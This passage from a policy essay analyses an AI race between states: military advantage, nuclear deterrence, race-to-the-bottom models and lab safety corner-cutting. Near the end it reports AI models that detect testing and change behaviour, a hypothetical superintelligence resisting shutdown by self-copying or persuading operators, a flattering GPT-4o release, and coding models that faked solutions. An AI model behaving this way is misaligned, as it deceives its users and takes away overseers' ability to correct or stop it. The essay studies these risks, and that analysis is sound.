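Cyber weapons avoid most of these problems. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. This is the best support for the idea of a quick, decisive blow. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Russia's failure to disable Ukraine by hacking, and argues that even AGI would have no reliable way into offline networks. Attackers have reached offline computers before, most famously when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges, probably on a USB stick. But that attack required long preparation against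 one site, and a disarming blow would have to succeed at hundreds of sites at about the same time.

### From weapons to victory

The Gulf War is a less useful guide than Aschenbrenner suggests. The coalition's advantage came from weapons its trained crews already had, and its aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that better technology produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis were also badly trained and had prepared their positions poorly. A war between the United States and China would differ in most of these respects.

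Weisiger, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania and wrote for its policy institute, Perry World House, gives a more general reason for doubt. Intelligence has limited value against good opponents because they make themselves unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a genius has no better chance than a child against someone who chooses at random. War offers more room for skill, but some of the same logic applies. In 1940 Germany defeated France by sending its tanks through the Ardennes while the Allies were looking north. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut the German army off, so even the best gamble an AGI could find might have failed.

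Defenders can also spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. A study of the war in Ukraine by RAND, an American research organisation, found that constant surveillance and long-range fire make attacking harder when the attacker cannot control the air. AI may strengthen this effect because it helps defenders see an attack coming. Both sides in Ukraine have answered new drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger concludes that an army using AGI would still need a constant supply of new equipment. He expects AGI to give it a real advantage over another advanced army, but a smaller one than over an army unprepared for modern war.

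Weisiger's argument is strong for AGI that is somewhat better than a good general staff and fights with recognisable weapons. It is weaker for superintelligence, which might invent weapons that nobody has imagined and so nobody can prepare to defend against. If the leader introduced new weapons faster than its rival could find countermeasures, each might work long enough for the leader to win. Such weapons are speculative, as Weisiger would point out, but so was the atomic bomb in 1930.

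In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND researchers Burdette and colleagues (2026) consider how AI could affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. They suggest the US military should use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, command by officers on the spot, and networks that keep working after an attack.

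Being outnumbered is a particular problem for a country that hopes to win with better technology. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* reports an example from the RAND study, based on a mathematical model from the First World War, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The best-known model from that period, Lanchester's square law, measures a force's strength as the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A side with a third as many drones would need each one to be more than nine times as effective to win. The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy drone, which real battles rarely allow. Still, it shows how a country with slightly worse AI and many more factories could win. The United States has for decades bought small numbers of very expensive weapons, so it would have to change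 more than most countries.

Winning battles may also fail to give the winner what it wants. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in about six weeks but ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The United States later overthrew both him and the Taliban in Afghanistan, but Weisiger points out that it could not impose the government it wanted in either country, and not for lack of military power. A decisive strategic advantage would have to overcome such resistance everywhere, as well as the strongest rivals' nuclear weapons.

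### Why adoption can matter more than invention

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why inventors often do not benefit most from their inventions. A new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had stronger carrier forces. They had invested more in aircraft, trained more pilots and worked out how to use carriers to attack.

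On this theory, AI models should spread quickly because private companies develop them and sell them to almost anyone, but armies will find it harder to reorganise around them. CSET names four parts of a military revolution: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. A laboratory can supply only the first. Officers have to write new doctrine (the agreed way of fighting), retrain their units, and sometimes give up posts or equipment they built their careers on. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that the country with the most advanced models will not necessarily gain the most from them.

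Advocates of racing can answer that advanced AI, unlike aircraft carriers, might write the doctrine, run the training and operate the weapons itself, which could make adoption much faster. It would help less with disputes over budgets and authority, because a general may understand the argument for change and still refuse to give up a tank division.

Slow adoption can cancel a lead. Suppose the leader gets a new model L months before its rival gets an equally good one. The leader takes D1 months to put its model into service, and the rival takes D2 months. The leader's forces then have the model L + D2 − D1 months before the rival's forces have theirs. This advantage disappears if the leader takes L months longer than the rival to put its model into service.

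| Case | L | D1 | D2 | Leader's advantage in the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 6 | 24 | 15 | −3 months |
| Leader doubles its lead in models | 12 | 24 | 15 | +3 months |
| Leader halves its adoption time | 6 | 12 | 15 | +9 months |
| Rival steals the model at once | 0 | 24 | 15 | −9 months |
| Cyber tool that both sides adopt in a month | 6 | 1 | 1 | +6 months |

In the starting case, the rival's forces get the model after 21 months and the leader's after 24, so the country with the better laboratories fields the technology three months later than its rival. Saving a month in adoption helps as much as gaining a month in research, which is the logic behind Hegseth's order to adopt new models within 30 days. The last row shows why a lead in models may matter more in cyber operations than on the battlefield.

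The same result holds if both countries keep updating their models. At any moment, the leader's troops would use models that its laboratories finished 24 months ago, and the rival's troops would use the equivalent of models from 21 months ago. If AI progress accelerated, those three months would give the rival a growing advantage in ability. An intelligence explosion therefore helps the leader's armed forces only if their adoption time also shrinks. The calculation assumes equally good adoption and equal numbers of weapons. It also treats D1 and D2 as fixed, although better AI would probably shorten both.

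### Five races

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the American contest with China into five races. RAND's Brian Jackson calls them a pentathlon (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026).

| Race | What a country has to do | Why the best model is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | Reach AGI first | China's top models are only months behind, and spies can steal the best ones |
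| National security | Get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies | US agencies buy slowly and resist change, while Beijing can direct companies to help its army |
| Economy | Use AI throughout industry and cope with lost jobs | China is ahead in factory automation |
| Global technology | Get other countries to use its chips, data centres and standards | Poorer countries may choose cheap Chinese systems that are good enough |
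| Race to the bottom | Avoid a disaster caused by cutting corners on safety | The country in the lead can also cause the accident |

A win in one race can help in another. Sales abroad pay for research, and better models can design better factory robots. But each race has its own obstacle, and many have little to do with how capable the model is. A new model cannot by itself make the Pentagon sign contracts faster or persuade an African finance minister to pay American prices. A country could also hurt its chances in one race by trying to win another. For instance, if the United States kept its best models secret to protect its lead in innovation, foreign companies would have more reason to build on Chinese ones.

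Jackson adds that accidents will reduce what each country gains. He borrows Jeffrey Ding's idea of a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon to spread it through society. He argues that the winner will be the country with the greatest total benefit after subtracting the damage. For example, suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 5 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 10 a year and loses only 2. Five years after the first country started, it is still slightly ahead, 25 to 24. A year later it is behind, 30 to 32.

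This reasoning works only if the second country gets its six years. Aschenbrenner expects no marathon to follow the sprint, because the winner's advantage would let it set the terms before anyone caught up. The conventional superiority he describes might be enough to do this against a country without nuclear weapons. Against China or Russia, the winner would first have to ensure that its opponent could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

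## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is dangerous to coerce, however far behind it is in AI. An American lead in AI could therefore bring dominance over Russia or China only if it took away their ability to retaliate. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to do this.

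North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now North Korea's nuclear missiles make an invasion too dangerous, and America's huge superiority in warheads, tanks and money has not persuaded Kim Jong Un to give up his arsenal. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a regime fighting for its survival may outbid a much richer opponent.

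A deterrent mainly protects a country's most vital interests. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used smuggled drones to attack Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, even though Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response (*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Foreign Affairs). Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival considers marginal, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An advantage far short of dominance could still decide who controls Taiwan.

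In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined how AI might undermine nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to destroy hidden submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down the missiles that survive, or block the order to launch. It would also have to destroy the missiles in fixed silos. Their positions are known, but the defender may be able to launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive.

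### Finding submarines

AI could pick out a submarine's faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and could guide underwater drones that follow it. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and considered submarines that navies will start to deploy in the 2030s. Its subtitle warned that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors as early as the 2030s. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, reports that China is already building a network of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space.

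Finding a submarine is much harder than watching the sky because water blocks radar almost completely. Navies mostly have to listen instead, and a modern submarine is quieter than the waves and ships around it. Nuclear submarines have even collided because neither crew detected the other. The defender can also use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, jam the enemy's sensors, or keep its submarines close to home in waters its own navy controls. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the nuclear powers could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies.

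The most recent technical study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), reviewed the technologies that feature in this debate and found that only one, AI analysis of passive sonar, can improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to the abstract for his MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current technical limits, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. His evidence on AI comes from unclassified research, so navies may know of better methods.

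In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more optimistic about satellites. He argues that a large constellation could use radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and lasers to spot submarines up to 200 metres down. But he concedes that radar works only in certain conditions, lasers need clear weather, and only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously. The attacker would need enough drones to follow every submarine at once, and the defender would probably notice them.

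Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy says that even then, the Americans could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a defending navy can also use new sensors to detect hostile vessels before they get close to its submarines.

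### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move between forests, tunnels and other hiding places. AI is well suited to finding them, because intelligence agencies have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and governments parade the launchers in public, which provides pictures for training a recognition model. An approximate position for each truck would be enough, since the attacker could cover the remaining search area with warheads. That area grows with the square of the time since the truck was last seen, so cutting the time to a quarter cuts the area to a sixteenth, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads.

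The defender can reverse some of this gain cheaply. If its trucks drive twice as fast, the area to be searched becomes four times larger again. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, hang nets over roads and build decoys that mimic launchers. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites themselves, though this might start the war it was trying to prevent. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) finds that the technologies that could make tracking persistent could also help the defender deceive the tracker and communicate with its own forces.

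In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots controlled the air and spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but a later official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Today's sensors and software are far better, so mobile launchers are probably less safe than they were. But an attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside Russia or China within minutes or hours, while also finding the country's submarines.

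### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack must track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them within 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths, help tell real warheads from decoys and speed up decisions. It could also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. The United States is pursuing a nationwide shield called Golden Dome, and Pimpale imagines a future system with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

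American defences could probably stop a single missile today but would do much worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy estimated that a system which might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. An opponent could also disguise its missile tests so that AI trained on them learns the wrong patterns, or use missiles that change course in flight.

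Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defence. A desperate state could also try to smuggle a small weapon across a border or hide one in the target country in advance. A perfect missile shield would not protect a city from a weapon already in its harbour, though the defender could also use AI to search for weapons delivered in these ways.

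### Disrupting command systems

Retaliation requires someone to detect the attack, decide on a response and get the order to the crews. AI-assisted hackers might blind the warning sensors, block the order, or delay a response long enough for other forces to destroy the defender's weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible and the most uncertain way AI could threaten command systems. It would need few factories, and frontier models are already good at finding flaws in software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts especially quickly.

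The United States uses more than 150 systems to command its nuclear forces. Nuclear states use several different channels and types of software, and some put command bunkers about 700 metres underground, where they might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Fearon recommends isolating the systems more strictly from outside networks and combining encryption with randomly generated codes printed on paper.

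Some nuclear forces can retaliate even if they lose all contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if the leadership was dead. These arrangements protect the deterrent but increase the danger from a false alarm.

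Outsiders know little about how well any of this would work. The rival's network almost certainly has flaws, but an attacker cannot test its malware there without risking discovery, and the rival, if it found the malware, might think a nuclear attack was beginning. The attacker would have to rely instead on a model of a network it only partly understands. Fearon has no answer to an AI that can blackmail or brainwash officers, but he says a country facing such an AI would have worse problems than the safety of its nuclear weapons.

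### How reliable a strike would have to be

If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 nuclear weapons, and the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
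| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of complete success must therefore fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. Missile defence makes this easier. If the first strike destroyed 98 per cent of the weapons and interceptors stopped 97.5 per cent of the rest, the combined rate would be 99.95 per cent. Against only ten weapons, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each is enough for a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, so a small arsenal could become vulnerable long before Russia's did.

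The weakest assumption here is that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', because a submarine carries many weapons, up to 200 according to Winter-Levy. If the 200 weapons in this example were split evenly among four submarines, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, two weapons would still survive on average. But the chance that none survives would rise from 13 to 96 per cent, because the attacker would have to succeed only four times. If it failed even once, it would face at least 50 weapons.

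A failure of command could disable many weapons at once. In the earlier example of 200 separate weapons, each with a 99 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of no retaliation is 13 per cent. If there is also a 90 per cent chance that hackers cut off the launch order to all of them until the war is over, that figure rises to 91 per cent, even though the attacker is no better at finding or hitting the weapons. Sealed letters and other backup arrangements matter so much because a crew that can act without a new order may still retaliate when the network is down.

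A single failure that affects many weapons at once can also ruin the attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a disguise that fools the attacker's recognition model and saves half the weapons, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, even if it destroys every weapon the model finds. The attacker might not discover the mistake until the defender launched the surviving missiles.

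These probabilities are invented, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the real ones. A disarming strike consists of thousands of steps that have to work together the first time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. To be 95 per cent confident that a method succeeds at least 99.95 per cent of the time, testers would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. They could run that many simulations, but these would not be realistic because they depend on guesses about the enemy's secrets. Fearon also points out that a defender can choose its movements at random, and no AI can predict a coin toss without information it has no way to get.

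### The case that AI changes the balance

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was already making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable. *AI and ISR*, an online essay, explains that arsenals have traditionally been protected by hardening, which uses concrete and steel to shield silos from nearby explosions, and by concealment, which keeps submarines and mobile launchers hidden. Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles undermine hardening and better sensors undermine concealment. Accuracy also permits smaller warheads with little fallout. Pimpale, who draws on their work, estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one. Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for silos, because their locations are known, whereas a submarine must be found before an accurate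 missile can hit it.

Pimpale argues that disarming a rival has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defending against missiles costs more than building them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, a country that struck first could afford to stop any of its rival's missiles that survived, and the rival could not restore the balance by building more.

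The example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, however. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even that is uncertain. Pimpale cites two launch companies that spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated these costs, a third to a half of their spending would remain. He expects production costs to fall too, because they include engineering work and the price of parts includes their makers' research. The rival would also have to stay far behind in AI for the years it takes to build and launch the satellites, but Chinese models have recently been only months behind American ones.

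Analysts also disagree about whether the attacker needs complete success. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90 per cent of Russia's weapons is almost worthless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. But US policy has long also aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a president believed that AI could reduce the loss that far, American threats might become more credible, and a rival might give way in a crisis even though it could still retaliate. This possibility seriously weakens the claim that AI changes nothing unless it enables a perfect strike. However, more leverage in some crises would still give the United States much less than the power to impose its will on everyone.

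*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns of a faster change. It argues that a rival close to superintelligence might gain a chance to carry out a disarming strike, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Edward Geist of RAND replies that AI may help deception more than detection, and calls it a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the attacker new abilities faster than the defender can adapt. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or sea drones and have time to respond, but it might not notice if the United States began analyzing its existing data with better software. A sudden advance in that software could therefore leave the rival exposed. American commanders would still need time to test the software and plan an attack,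 and the president would have to risk American cities on their conclusions.

Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh among those who think that the first superintelligence could let its owner take over the world. A list of known countermeasures is weak evidence against such an outcome because, as Winter-Levy acknowledges, a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. Fearon accepts that the limits he proposes, such as the laws of physics and the unpredictability of random choices, are loose. But he argues that if any imaginable power is possible, there is no basis for making policy. No government could then trust even its own leaders with superintelligence, and the rational course would be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a good argument against racing for such powers, but it doesn't settle whether they are possible.

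## How racing changes the risks a state will accept

A government can join a race for superintelligence if it believes the possible gain is worth the risk, even if it isn't sure that a lead in AI would overcome a rival's nuclear forces. One risk is an accident that harms everyone, such as losing control of a very capable AI system. Every government in the race may fear such an accident, yet each may do less to prevent it than it would without rivals, because staff and computing power used for safety can't also be used to speed up development.

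### How much risk is worth running

In an invented example, a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, a moratorium in which both sides stop at 30, and a catastrophe at −500. If p is its chance of winning and r is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth (1 − r) × 100p − 500r. This equals the value of the moratorium when r = (100p − 30) / (100p + 500).

A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning should therefore race only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 5.4 per cent. If it wrongly believes its chance is 90 per cent, it will accept a risk of up to about 10.2 per cent, nearly twice as high. Suppose its real chance is 60 per cent and the risk is 8 per cent. Racing is then worth about 15, half as much as the moratorium, but the overconfident government calculates about 43 and races. Two rivals that each put their chance of winning at 60 per cent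 can't both be right, and leaders have several reasons to overrate their chances.

These figures assume that the rival would stop too. If the rival would race regardless, with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, the expected value of holding back falls from 30 to −25.

| Believed chance of winning | Highest acceptable risk if the rival would also stop | Highest acceptable risk if the rival would race alone at 5% risk |
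| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 10.2% | 19.5% |

The state in the middle row fears a catastrophe as much as before, but it now accepts nearly three times the risk because stopping would no longer keep it safe.

### When each side chooses its own level of safety

Developers partly choose the risk that the example treats as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

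A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7, which means a risk of disaster of just over 30 per cent. With an enmity of 1, it would take that risk, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety level until the other team has nothing to gain by going lower. That level equals the leader's lead divided by enmity, here 0.3. The leader still wins, but with a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the risk would be 40 per cent, and at 0.3 or below the leader could choose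 complete safety without being overtaken.

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
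| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, it has a specific reason to take the risk. Learning about rivals usually adds to the danger, though the third row is an exception. More competitors also generally raise the risk. In the second row, having five teams instead of two would raise it from 42 to 67 per cent under full information.

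Nobody can measure µ or enmity in the real world, so the percentages are useful for showing the direction of each effect, not as forecasts. In 2013 the paper described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories can now compare their AI models on shared tests within days of a release, so if the paper's model is right, the field has moved towards the more dangerous conditions.

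### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) included in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They use a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better performer wins, not how much the winner gains. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and over 99 per cent when it is 50.

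Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether knowledge about rivals makes the race safer. States that learn they are far apart in capability may compete less hard, while states that learn they are close may drop their precautions. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. The warning against knowing too much about rivals therefore applies mainly to predictable races.

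Decisiveness, or how much extra effort improves the chance of winning a race, tends to rise as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no clear effect on who would build one first. AI developers can now predict fairly well how much a given increase in computing power will improve a model, which suggests that decisiveness has risen. But new methods, such as the reasoning technique behind DeepSeek's R1, still change which developers lead, and nobody has estimated how decisive effort is in AI.

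The paper's historical cases are weaker evidence than its mathematics. South Africa built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and the paper credits the country's secrecy about them with avoiding a race. But South Africa's neighbours had little ability to build such weapons, so they might not have raced even if they had known.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster before anyone wins. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but remains exposed to the other's carelessness. When enmity is 0.9 and both sides matter equally for overall safety, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's invest up to 45 per cent less in safety than they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This version fits AI better than the basic one because laboratories run dangerous experiments long before reaching superintelligence.

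Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state usually doesn't gamble on a risky technology if it is far behind its rival or if the rivalry is only moderate. The dangerous competitor is a bitter rival that is close enough behind to win by cutting corners. China, several months behind the United States, could fit this description if its leaders thought the first superintelligence would settle the contest, but their present policies suggest that they don't.

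The same paper warns that progress in safety can make states more willing to race. In the break-even example, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning prefers a moratorium when the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. If researchers halve the risk to 4 per cent, the state races. It expects to be better off, but everyone else now faces a 4 per cent risk that the moratorium would have avoided. Safety research is still valuable if states are going to race anyway, because it then lowers the risk directly.

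Competition inside a country can have similar effects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a study from the University of Chicago, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. So a large American lead over China would not be enough to let OpenAI slow down, because OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google.

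### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Many critics of a moratorium argue that a state gains by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model measures the cost of the catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

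| Assumptions | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Each pauses, even if the rival races, if it costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loser gets nothing and the better side usually wins | 1.6 wins | 8.9 wins |
| The loser gets nothing and luck matters more | 0.8 wins | 2.2 wins |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value and the better side usually wins | 0.8 wins | 5.9 wins |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A catastrophe five times as bad as a win is good, as in the break-even example, falls in this range in the first and third rows. Fear of an accident is then strong enough to support a pause, but only if each state can trust that the other has stopped.

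A lead affects the two sides' calculations differently. Under the first row's assumptions, suppose one state would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. That state pauses, regardless of what its rival does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of winning. The laggard keeps racing until the harm exceeds about 3.6 times that value, because it has little hope of winning any other way. The leader's restraint may therefore fail to persuade the laggard to pause.

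Roussel and colleagues show that racing isn't automatically the rational choice, though several of their assumptions favour pausing. In their model, a pause still ends with somebody winning safely, so it is more attractive than a ban that leaves both sides with nothing. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

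The thresholds also depend on how costly leaders believe a catastrophe would be. The paper argues that governments have begun to take that cost more seriously, and cites the international AI safety summits and the new safety institutes. Most of those examples date from 2023 and 2024, before Hegseth ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

### Losing control as a third danger

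Earlier arms races could end in defeat or war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence adds a third danger, that people lose control of the technology. A state that won the race would still face this danger, because it might lose control of its own system.

Their argument starts from the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goals. Developers may specify a goal badly, and a capable system may pursue what they specified instead of what they meant. Training rewards a system for what it does, but developers mostly don't know why it does it, so it may behave differently once it is in use. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and some adjust their behaviour. A system can also achieve nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence could therefore harm people without being hostile to them, just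 as dam builders destroy an anthill in the valley they flood. It might also prevent a shutdown by copying itself to other computers or persuading its operators not to switch it off.

A race makes each of these problems harder to solve. It leaves less time for alignment research and draws staff and money away from it. It also makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to cooperate, and secrecy limits public debate. If many projects are under way, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone.

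How far this should restrain a government depends on how likely it thinks the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such a system might still be weak enough to stop. They also quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. James Fearon holds that unimaginable powers are no basis for policy. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

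In the break-even example, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 5.4 per cent if it values the loss at 500. If the catastrophe is human extinction and leaders count it as a hundred times worse, the limit falls to 0.06 per cent, so even someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could refuse to race. But a leader who treats loss of control as science fiction will put its probability at zero, and then the size of the loss won't affect the decision.

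### Corner-cutting in the laboratories

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume that competition was already lowering standards in 2025. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers used to have months with some new models before release, but by 2025 they often had only days or weeks. Companies also expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years, while RAND researchers judged that the companies were years away from being able to protect such systems against the best state hackers.

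Testing may have become shorter because the companies got better at it, but Brundage argues that better testing should catch more faults before release, and obvious ones kept getting through. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding models from several companies cheated by producing work that only looked like a solution. However, consumer software often ships with faults even where nobody fears a race to AGI. The policy clauses are better evidence of competition, because in them the companies say that their own caution depends on their rivals'.

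Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company's revised policy drops the pledge when it has no significant lead over a competitor. This is the year's clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because a company known for caution made its willingness to pause depend on its lead, much as the lead limits how safe the leader can be in the 2013 model.

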